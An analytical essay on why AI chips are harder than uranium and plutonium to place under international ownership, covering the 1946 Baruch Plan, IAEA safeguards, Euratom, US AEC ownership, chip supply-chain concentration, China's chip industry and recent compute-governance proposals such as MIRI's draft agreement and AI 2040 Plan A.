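# Why AI chips are harder than uranium and plutonium to place under international ownership

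## International custody of nuclear material and the proposals to extend it to AI chips

Under international control of nuclear material, a body made up of several states owns, holds or inspects the uranium and plutonium that could go into a bomb. Governments have argued over such arrangements since 1946 and have put some of them into practice, most notably the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations that began work in 1957. In the past few years, researchers and campaigners have proposed comparable arrangements for AI chips, the high-performance data-centre processors on which companies train and run AI models. They start from the fact that both technologies depend on a physical object that is expensive, hard to make and possible to count. International control can range from inspection to a world monopoly, and most current proposals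 for chips are much closer to inspection.

### Fissile material and safeguards

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. One such material is uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Mined uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a state that wants a uranium bomb must enrich it. Today this usually means passing the uranium as a gas through long chains of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter atoms from slightly heavier ones. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235 and typically 3 to 5%. Weapons need highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20%, and designers prefer about 90%. The other important material is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel when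 the common isotope uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and must then be chemically separated from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

International control focuses on the production of fissile material because every nuclear bomb requires it and producing it is the hardest step in building one. The general principles of bomb design have been public for decades, and uranium ore is found in many countries, but plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium are few, expensive and slow to build.

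The IAEA's safeguards, its measures for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, consist mostly of bookkeeping. The operator of a plant declares an opening stock, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves, and compares the result with a physical count at the end of the period. Inspectors check the declared figures against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has opened a store between visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity, the amount from which it assumes a state could make one bomb, before the state could turn it into a weapon. A significant quantity is, for example, 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The time the agency has to detect a loss depends on the breakout time, which is how long a holder needs to turn permitted material or equipment to a forbidden purpose.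 Safeguards do not physically prevent diversion, but they warn other governments, which then decide how to respond.

### The plans of 1946

The earliest American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, went much further than this. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the technical work to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, sat on the board and shaped much of its thinking. The State Department published the report that March.

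Lilienthal's board concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. If states may lawfully run their own enrichment plants, an inspector who finds one must still work out what its owners mean to do with the product, and the plant may look much the same whatever they intend. The board therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take the dangerous activities out of national hands. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines (a reactor can turn thorium into a fissile form of uranium), and it would own and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that produced plutonium in quantity. It would also do the research on atomic explosives, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone they had to watch. States and private firms could do work the board judged safe, such as medicine with radioactive isotopes and small research reactors, under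 the Authority's licence. Inspection would then be much simpler, because any enrichment plant that did not belong to the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said about it.

The board also considered the risk of theft by governments. It wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stocks across countries, so that if one state seized those on its own soil, its rivals could do the same, and the first state would still need time to make bombs.

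Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, put a revised version to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The Authority would still own or manage dangerous work and license and inspect the rest. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which a treaty would ban the weapons and have existing stocks destroyed within three months, and control would follow. He also wanted to keep the veto. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and there could be no treaty without Soviet agreement.

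*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects the explanations of the Baruch Plan's failure that writers on AI governance have drawn on. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a history of the episode, blame the onset of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvre. Boudreaux and colleagues hold that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. The plan's order of steps lends support to that suspicion. The Soviet Union would have opened its mines and territory to the Authority while the United States still held the world's only bombs, and the United States would have kept the experience of making them even after disposing of them.

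Governments eventually built a more limited system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, and the five recognised weapon states keep their arsenals. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think this bargain became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons.

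### Title, custody and monitoring

The Atomic Development Authority would have combined title, custody and monitoring, three powers that later arrangements keep apart. Title is legal ownership, regardless of who holds or uses the property. Custody is physical possession and control of access. Monitoring is the ability to see what is there and what the custodian does with it.

In ordinary commerce, different parties often own, hold and use the same equipment. An AI company may rent time on chips that belong to a finance company and sit in a third firm's building. Rights and responsibilities for nuclear material are also divided. Under safeguards, the IAEA monitors the material while states and companies keep title and custody. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, has formal title to its members' civil fissile material, but the users keep it in their own plants. The IAEA also owns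 a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan.

The distinction between monitoring, custody and ownership matters most when somebody breaks the rules. A monitor can report the violation, and a custodian can lock the facility or cut its power. An owner without custody has only a legal claim, which depends on courts or armies willing to enforce it, so title by itself adds little physical security. In the 1946 scheme, ownership was valuable because it would have made the mere existence of a rival plant illegal, an advantage that depends on the Authority owning every lawful plant.

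### What AI chips do

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". AI chips, which supply the compute, are processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. During training, many connected chips process a large body of text, images or other data. At each step, the training program measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to reduce that error. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the chips use them to answer a question, write code or carry out another task. The same chip can usually do both training and inference.

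Governing AI through its chips appeals to researchers mainly because datasets, algorithms and trained model weights are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that distinguish compute. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a supplier can refuse to hand them over. Their performance is quantifiable, and a handful of companies dominate several steps in making them. The UN's advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise treats compute as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing, either by controlling where the hardware goes or by changing its design.

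Sastry and colleagues discuss measures that don't require changing who owns the chips, including an international chip registry, reporting rules for large training runs, and a joint international AI project. They note that they disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

### What the current proposals ask for

The most detailed legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially better than people at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if companies built it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would prohibit training runs above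 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ceiling is deliberately low, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods.

The agreement would be enforced by monitoring the chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments would file a register of the chips and update it every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and scrap chips only under supervision, even broken ones.

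The figure of 16 comes partly from a calculation of how quickly the largest permitted unmonitored cluster could reach the monitoring and prohibition thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at half their nominal speed in an 8-bit number format perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate they reach the monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and the prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. The figure serves some of the same purpose for chips as the significant quantity does for plutonium, but it is less durable. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful for making a bomb in ten years as it is now, whereas better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing that a given AI capability requires. Scher and colleagues concede that governments might have to lower the threshold.

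An earlier version of MIRI's scheme relied on a highly centralised international authority. The 2025 draft instead gives most verification work to the American and Chinese governments, with a technical body to coordinate them. The two governments form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and either can veto the technical body. Their inspectors would have to be physically present and approve each monitored training run in writing. The notes to the draft state that consolidating chips "does not require that governments take ownership of chips". Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do, giving up custody but keeping title.

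In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, published a more optimistic plan. "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends what governments should do, in the form of a year-by-year story. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. In the scenario, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba continue to train models in these data centres and sell their services, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together.

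Each government can also halt the other's computing by moving to seize its data centres. In *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could reach them quickly. If the deal collapses, the nearby power moves in and the owner destroys the chips before losing them, which the scenario calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Lilienthal's board also chose locations with seizure in mind, but it wanted the plants to survive and balance one another, whereas Plan A relies on the threat that the chips will be destroyed.

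The plan is much less clear about what the governments would do short of that. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes it for describing at length how each side could destroy the other's compute but hardly at all how they would settle a disagreement about its use. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency plus case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. That may be true, but the objection is serious for anyone who wants governments to sign, because disagreement over who could block a decision helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Baruch wanted no veto over punishment, MIRI's draft gives each of two powers a veto over nearly everything, and Plan A leaves the matter to the two presidents.

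Two other proposals would have an international body hold more chips. The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute, meaning chips in clusters large enough to train the most capable models or run them at scale, into a few secure sites. An organisation that controlled those sites would have custody on a scale the IAEA has never approached, whether or not it also owned the chips. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would forbid such development everywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across all or most cognitive tasks.) The consortium would need a large cluster, and any chips it bought would be internationally owned. But its monopoly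 would cover only the development of advanced AI, so firms elsewhere could keep their chips and use them for narrower kinds of AI.

Neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A includes international ownership. The consortium's scheme applies it only to the consortium's own equipment, and the compute organisation needs custody far more than legal ownership. None of the four proposals matches the 1946 design, which would have given one authority both a monopoly on dangerous work and ownership of the material. Rufo Guerreschi heads a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which campaigns for a US-China treaty modelled on Baruch's 1946 offer.

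MIRI stops at monitoring partly for reasons of feasibility, but it also disagrees with supporters of a joint project about what would be safe. Those supporters think a single careful builder would be safer than several in a race. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody, including an international institution, yet knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue human values. If they are right, changing the owner would not remove the main danger, but halting training could, whoever the owner was.

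### The comparison between chips and uranium

In an appendix entitled "The Compute-Uranium Analogy", Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with that of AI models. Miners dig up uranium ore, a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a plant enriches it to a low or high grade. Chip factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, and both products have peaceful and harmful uses. Governments track uranium with export controls, serial numbers, inspections and remote monitoring, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that they could track chips similarly. They think compute may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in the chip supply chain have a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear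 Suppliers Group (a club of exporting states) controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A footnote corrects the comparison of chips to uranium. Enrichment processes uranium, while training uses chips to process data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

The correction appears only in a footnote, but it matters to the case for ownership because it makes AI chips comparable to centrifuges rather than to nuclear material. Nuclear accountants track a material, and every kilogram that enters a plant must end up somewhere. An international body that owned every AI chip could still lose control of the models trained on them, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Even a perfect inventory would not show whether a particular chip had spent the past month on permitted inference or on a forbidden training run. The owner would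 have to monitor the computation itself, just as an inspector who did not own the chips would.

Sastry and colleagues raise several limits of their own. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors cannot use radiation to measure their properties as they can with nuclear samples. Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow range of likely uses, while a capable model has a great many. They treat the release of model weights as the most significant limit. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough for a state to get one, but someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the huge cost of training and needs only moderate expertise and far less compute to run the model.

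Even so, they find the nuclear record encouraging. They point to a low rate of proliferation and the absence of nuclear terrorism in almost eighty years, and they call the system a proof of concept for governing a sought-after dual-use technology worldwide. This seems to me too generous when applied to chips, because part of that record depends on two features they have just said compute lacks. Nuclear material is easy to detect, and weapon designs are of little use without it.

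<!-- Correction: the last sentence above should begin "That is too generous a reading for chips in particular, since part of that record rests on". -->

Other writers use the comparison for many purposes. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy, and sorted them by subject: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The idea of an "IAEA for AI" comes up often and meets heavy criticism. Critics point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Baker, one of the more hopeful writers in the review, thinks verification could become manageable if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early. Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revive the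 Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, while admitting how much sovereignty states would have to give up.

Hatz mainly concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison provides a vocabulary for deterrence and arms control, draws attention to failures that should not be repeated, such as the Baruch Plan, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. The review cannot show how widely scholars accept the comparison, because Hatz excluded works that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI. These exclusions probably bias the sample towards people who find the comparison helpful.

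The defence also covers less than an advocate of international ownership would need. Uranium can provide a vocabulary or a cautionary tale for chips even if the two differ greatly, but a plan to copy an institution requires checking each feature the institution relied on. Lilienthal's board could recommend ownership because it believed that the dangerous material came from a limited number of mines and plants, and that an authority could take these over and tell dangerous work from safe work by looking at the facility.

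## Scarcity in uranium mining and in chip manufacture

Lilienthal's board was right that only a few plants could make fissile material, but it expected too much from control of the mines, a mistake that is still common. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no counterpart to the "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials" on which nuclear technology depends. American officials held much the same view of uranium in the 1940s and tried to buy it up.

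### The attempt to corner uranium

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report explains that ore seemed the natural place to start because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The board observed that protection against misuse would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Thorium is slightly more abundant than uranium, but it cannot sustain a chain reaction without uranium. The board concluded that complete control of uranium would be enough as far as raw materials went, but it added thorium to the scheme in case some uranium escaped control and made thorium usable.

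The board knew that both elements occur all over the world and that prospectors would find more of them. It relied on geologists' opinion that rich deposits form only under very special conditions, so the areas to survey and control would be fairly few. Under the report's plan, the Authority would search continuously for new deposits and study ways of extracting the metals from poor ores. The board wanted arrangements with a reasonable chance of working for a decade or two.

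By then the United States and Britain had been trying for two years to build their own monopoly. General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, wanted to secure ore for the project and keep it from the Soviet Union. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In 1944 the two governments created the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy mineral rights. To hide the spending from Congress, the project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. That year he bought more than 3.4 million pounds (about 1,500 tonnes) of uranium from the Belgian Congo alone. The Trust spent close to $40 million in its first three years, according to a later article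 by the museum.

Groves reported the results in a secret letter of 3 December 1945. The Trust's countries controlled 97% of the world's uranium output and about 65% of its thorium. The uranium figure covers output from countries that were already mining, though later accounts often give it as a share of the world's known uranium. Groves also looked ten years or more ahead, to large, low-grade deposits that might be mined regardless of cost. The Trust controlled 35% of those, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves told his superiors that complete control was impossible. When their committee met to hear the letter, he also asked them to note a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium, according to minutes published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

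Stalin was willing to spend almost anything to get uranium. The first Soviet ore came mostly from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while geologists and miners opened up remote deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan. They could build on the work of Russian prospectors, who had found radium in Central Asia at the end of the nineteenth century (Mellor, *Soviet uranium boosters*, 2021). By 1948 the mines could supply enough uranium for enrichment on an industrial scale, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves had told the Senate that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. The historian Michael Gordin judges in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the lack of ore significantly hampered the Soviet project. The Trust therefore delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, but by much less than Groves, its chairman, had expected.

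The governments behind the Trust were also finding more uranium. Before the war, uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials*, Carroll Wilson, general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, announced in December 1949 that adequate supplies were assured because the commission had learned to process the low-grade ores of the Colorado plateau. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* puts known recoverable uranium at 7,934,500 tonnes at the start of 2023, more than 5,000 times what Groves bought from the Congo in 1944.

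An ore monopoly would have needed to be almost perfect. Groves assumed in his letter that a working stock of 100 tons of uranium and thorium was enough to run an atomic project. A state needs only a tiny fraction of the world's total, so a control regime that missed one modest deposit could fail completely.

### Enrichment as the lasting bottleneck

Standard IAEA agreements require no accounting at uranium mines or mills, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The stricter agreements that many states have signed since the 1990s let inspectors visit mines but forbid routine checks of the mines' figures. Safeguards concentrate on later stages, especially enrichment plants and the reprocessing plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel.

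According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, four companies held nearly all of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022: Russia's Rosatom (44%), the British-Dutch-German firm Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano. World capacity that year was 61.5 million separative work units (SWU) a year, a unit that measures the effort of separating one isotope from another. But companies add capacity when customers will pay for it. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), Orano is enlarging its French plant from 7.5 to 10 million SWU a year and plans a second plant, of 7.4 million, in Tennessee. Urenco completed the first phase of an expansion in New Mexico in April 2026.

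Plutonium and enriched uranium are industrial products, as chips are, although Horowitz and Kahn call them "specialized minerals". Neither comes out of the ground in a usable form. The natural limit that helps nuclear control is the lack of a substitute for these materials, which holds however cheap the ore is.

Market shares also make enrichment look harder than it is. By the standard formula for separating isotopes, producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 SWU. A plant with less than a thousandth of the capacity of Orano's French plant could do that in a year. Pakistan has no share of the commercial market, yet it enriched enough uranium for a nuclear arsenal. Centrifuges, which replaced the enormous gaseous diffusion plants of the 1940s, have made small plants easier to build and hide.

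### Who can make an AI chip

Making an AI chip involves several industries. A design firm lays out the circuits. A chip factory prints them layer by layer on silicon wafers, using lithography machines that project the pattern as light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which is very difficult to generate and focus. Memory companies stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a common base.

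| Step | Leading firms outside China | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and a few others | Huawei, Cambricon and smaller rivals |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None selling machines; one prototype |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung, Intel | SMIC and Hua Hong, with older machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, some way behind |
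| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor | JCET and others |

Even where the table lists several firms, one usually dominates. Sastry and colleagues cite figures from 2021 to 2023 that give Nvidia more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for chips in the 10-nanometre class and below, and Samsung had the rest. These figures are old, and Google and Amazon have since expanded their own chip lines. But they too depend on TSMC to make the chips, so more competition in design has done little to reduce concentration in the later stages of production.

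Sastry and colleagues contrast chip manufacture with the nuclear suppliers' control list, where each item has between 6 and 59 makers. The contrast is strongest for lithography, because an EUV machine is the same kind of item as the equipment on that list and has only one maker. It is weaker for the finished product, where concentration is similar. Four companies sell almost all commercial enrichment, and three make almost all HBM.

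The bigger difference is how much a violator needs. A small enrichment plant can produce enough uranium for a bomb, whereas Sastry and colleagues estimate that advanced models require tens of thousands of chips, and American companies now install them by the hundred thousand. A state that hid a thousand chips from inspectors would have only a modest data centre. A regime for chips can therefore tolerate some leakage if its rules apply only to frontier-scale compute. It would lose that advantage with a threshold as low as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft.

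### Scarcity that money can reduce

Manufacturing capacity, not a shortage of minerals in the earth's crust, limits the supply of AI chips. Companies can add capacity by building more factories, but this takes a long time. Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain highly inelastic, meaning that output rises little in the short run even if buyers offer much more. EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a newcomer would have to repeat much of that work before selling its first machine.

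In 2026 two of the tightest limits are memory and electricity. SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, announced in October 2025 that customers had already claimed all the memory it could make in 2026. Days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it was short of buildings with a power supply. Both shortages are temporary, since memory companies are building factories and utilities are building power stations. The limit on memory would be more useful to an international authority, because a few governments can withhold HBM, whereas no group of states could withhold electricity in the same way. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean and the third is American, and the United States has restricted the sale of HBM to China since December 2024.

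High prices brought new supplies of uranium from Colorado, and they encourage chip production in a similar way. An international owner that kept chips scarce to slow AI down would raise the profits of anyone able to make them outside its control. Governments that fear being cut off also have a reason to invest in chip production, whatever chips cost. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that American export controls were giving others an incentive to build an advanced chip industry without American parts, and China is now the main test of that warning.

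### China's own chips in 2026

China wanted a chip industry long before the United States imposed export controls. It founded SMIC, now its leading chip manufacturer, in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that two rounds of American controls had "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". In the first, the Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. In the second, in October 2022 and October 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them.

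The effect on the Chinese market has been large. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip sales. In 2025, Chinese firms had 41%, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. For 2026, he reports an expected output of 750,000 units of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, and a planned 500,000 units from its rival Cambricon. Huawei has also made the new chip more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it easier to switch from Nvidia.

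These unit counts overstate China's position, because each chip does less. Chan expects Chinese chips to remain significantly behind Nvidia's in processing speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Huawei compensates by wiring many chips into one machine, such as the CloudMatrix 384, but this uses more electricity for the same work.

The main obstacle is fabrication. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to make their most advanced chips with the previous generation of lithography. They expose the same layer several times to get finer detail, which ruins more chips and makes the working ones expensive. SMIC and its partners still hope to raise their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one or two years, from 20,000 to 100,000. Chan's testimony gives the 20,000 as a yearly rate, but it is probably monthly, because at 20,000 wafers a year, each wafer would have to yield more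 than 60 working chips to meet Huawei's and Cambricon's targets. That is close to the total number of large chips that fit on a wafer.

Chinese companies are also trying to replace the imported machines. SMIC has begun testing China's first domestic version of the older kind of lithography machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. Chan thinks commercial use of the prototype is likely years away. He concludes that export controls have slowed China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its AI progress in the long run, and may even speed up its chip industry. The Trust's embargo similarly delayed the Soviet Union while its miners dug for uranium.

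### How long the concentration can last

Horowitz and Kahn draw a stronger conclusion from the same trend. They describe the IAEA and the system around it as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. In their view, AI has no such input. They concede that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate their markets, but think that Chinese companies can in time match them. They also argue that controls can only cause delay, because slightly less sophisticated chips are still highly effective, smugglers already evade the controls, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware.

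Baker takes nearly the opposite view. He describes the supply of high-end chips as highly concentrated, and uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities as relatively decentralised.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by control. When Sastry and colleagues call chips excludable, they mean that whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it, for example by unplugging it. That will still be true of a Huawei chip made entirely in China. Horowitz and Kahn use control to mean that outsiders cannot make the item themselves. Enriched uranium fails that standard too, since the Soviet Union, Pakistan and others made their own. Nuclear controls have worked for decades by making production slow, expensive and likely to be noticed, and chip controls could aim to do the same.

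Horowitz and Kahn's argument is stronger when they compare the value of partial success. Even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI increases gradually. An embargo on the best chips therefore leaves its target with second-best chips and most of the economic benefit. But this gradual increase also helps those trying to control chips, because a state that gets only a few gains little.

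How long each claim holds depends on the country. Baker's description is accurate today and will probably remain so for EUV machines until at least the end of the decade, given how long ASML took to develop them and how far the Shenzhen prototype is from production. It is already becoming less accurate for China as a whole. Horowitz and Kahn's claim is partly true of China now, for chips below the top tier, and could be largely true in the 2030s if Chinese manufacturers master EUV lithography. It is much less true of other countries. A country without a chip industry that lost access to both American and Chinese suppliers would have almost no other source of chips, and that could last for decades.

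A Chinese chip industry would defeat a one-sided embargo, but it is less of a threat to a joint agreement. MIRI's draft and Plan A both count on China as a member, so the agreement would cover Chinese factories. Inspectors would have to watch a second supply chain, with perhaps a few dozen more sites. Their task would still be easier than that of the 1946 Authority, which would have had to keep surveying the earth for new uranium. A new advanced chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build, and it needs machines that very few companies can supply.

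Chinese self-sufficiency would do more damage if China later wanted to leave the agreement. If China had left such an agreement in 2022, it would have lost its supply of advanced chips almost immediately. With its own lithography machines, it could keep making them, and the other members would lose their main peaceful means of holding it to the agreement.

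## Private manufacture and the transfer of ownership

Most AI chips, wherever they are made, become the property of private companies. To own them, an international body would have to buy them or persuade governments to take them and hand them over, and either way someone would have to pay the owners. The planners of 1946 did not have this expense because the material that Lilienthal's board wanted to give the Atomic Development Authority already belonged to a state. Governments had built the first enrichment plants and plutonium reactors as wartime projects.

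### American government ownership, 1946 to 1964

In August 1946, while the UN commission was still debating Baruch's proposal, the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. It barred private ownership of fissile material in the United States and transferred ownership of it to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC also owned the production plants, but companies ran them under contract. General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and Union Carbide operated the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

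A new Act in 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence but kept the fuel under federal ownership. Power companies leased their enriched uranium from the AEC. Under their licences, the United States held title at all times to any fissile material their reactors used or produced, including plutonium, according to legislative notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. The Act also provided compensation for private owners of such material, according to the US Code on govinfo, but this probably cost very little because almost nobody outside the government had any.

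Congress ended the monopoly ten years later. President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said that compulsory federal ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The AEC had proposed the bill partly to save money. According to its *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965), continued leasing might have tied up three or four billion dollars of public money in reactor fuel by 1980. The AEC's entire net operating cost in the 1964 fiscal year was $2.7 billion.

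The transfer to private ownership took nine years. Companies could own fuel as soon as Johnson signed the law, and the AEC had to stop leasing it to power reactors by the end of June 1973. From 1969 the AEC could enrich a customer's own uranium for a fee. The AEC expected the cost of buying fuel to add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) to the price of a kilowatt-hour at most reactors, but thought competition among suppliers would offset the increase in the 1970s.

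Congress kept the licences and the security rules. It also rewrote the Act's statement of purpose to extend government control to material "whether owned by the Government or others". The same amendment added the aim of preserving the government's ability to make and enforce agreements with other nations on nuclear materials and weapons. Congress evidently believed that the United States could keep international promises about uranium it did not own.

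The AEC gave up ownership of nuclear material when the civilian industry became large enough to make government ownership expensive. AI chips already have a civilian industry that large, and its owners would have to be bought out before public ownership could begin.

<br>

### What Euratom owns

Six western European states founded Euratom in 1957 and, like the United States at the time, chose public ownership of fissile material. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. The rule covers any such material that a member state, person or company produces or imports, as long as the Community's safeguards apply to it. The safeguards do not apply to material in France's nuclear weapons, so the Community does not own it.

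Article 87 then gives most of the benefits of ownership back to the holder. Anyone who has properly acquired the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", so a power company may use up the Community's property in its reactor. The holder must still accept safeguards, follow health and safety rules, and respect the right of Euratom's supply agency to buy material before other customers.

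The Community acquired all this without paying for it, through a ledger described in Articles 88 and 89. Suppose a company produces plutonium worth €10 million. The Community owes the company €10 million for ownership of the plutonium, but the company owes the Community the same amount for keeping possession of it, so the debts cancel. The company bears any later loss in the plutonium's value and keeps any gain.

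This title adds little to the Community's power over the material. If the member states repealed Article 86, inspectors would keep their access and the supply agency would keep its option to buy, because other chapters of the treaty grant those powers. Article 2 lists preventing diversion and exercising ownership as separate tasks. When Britain left Euratom in 2020, the withdrawal agreement ended the Community's ownership of the material on British soil, and the material stayed there.

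Title may still offer some small advantages. If a company goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot sell the Community's plutonium as an ordinary asset. An owner can also ask a foreign court to return stolen property, which could help recover chips smuggled abroad. But a licensing law could forbid the same sales, and a court in a country outside the agreement might ignore the claim.

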